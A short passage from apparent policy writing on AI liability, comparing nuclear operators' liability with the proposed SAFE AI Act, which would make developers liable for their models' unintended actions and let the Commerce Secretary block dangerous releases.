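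Other rules have to deal with the danger itself. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators who fail to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm caused by third parties, whatever the operators have told the public. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current federal proposals. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In early December 2026 it was a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
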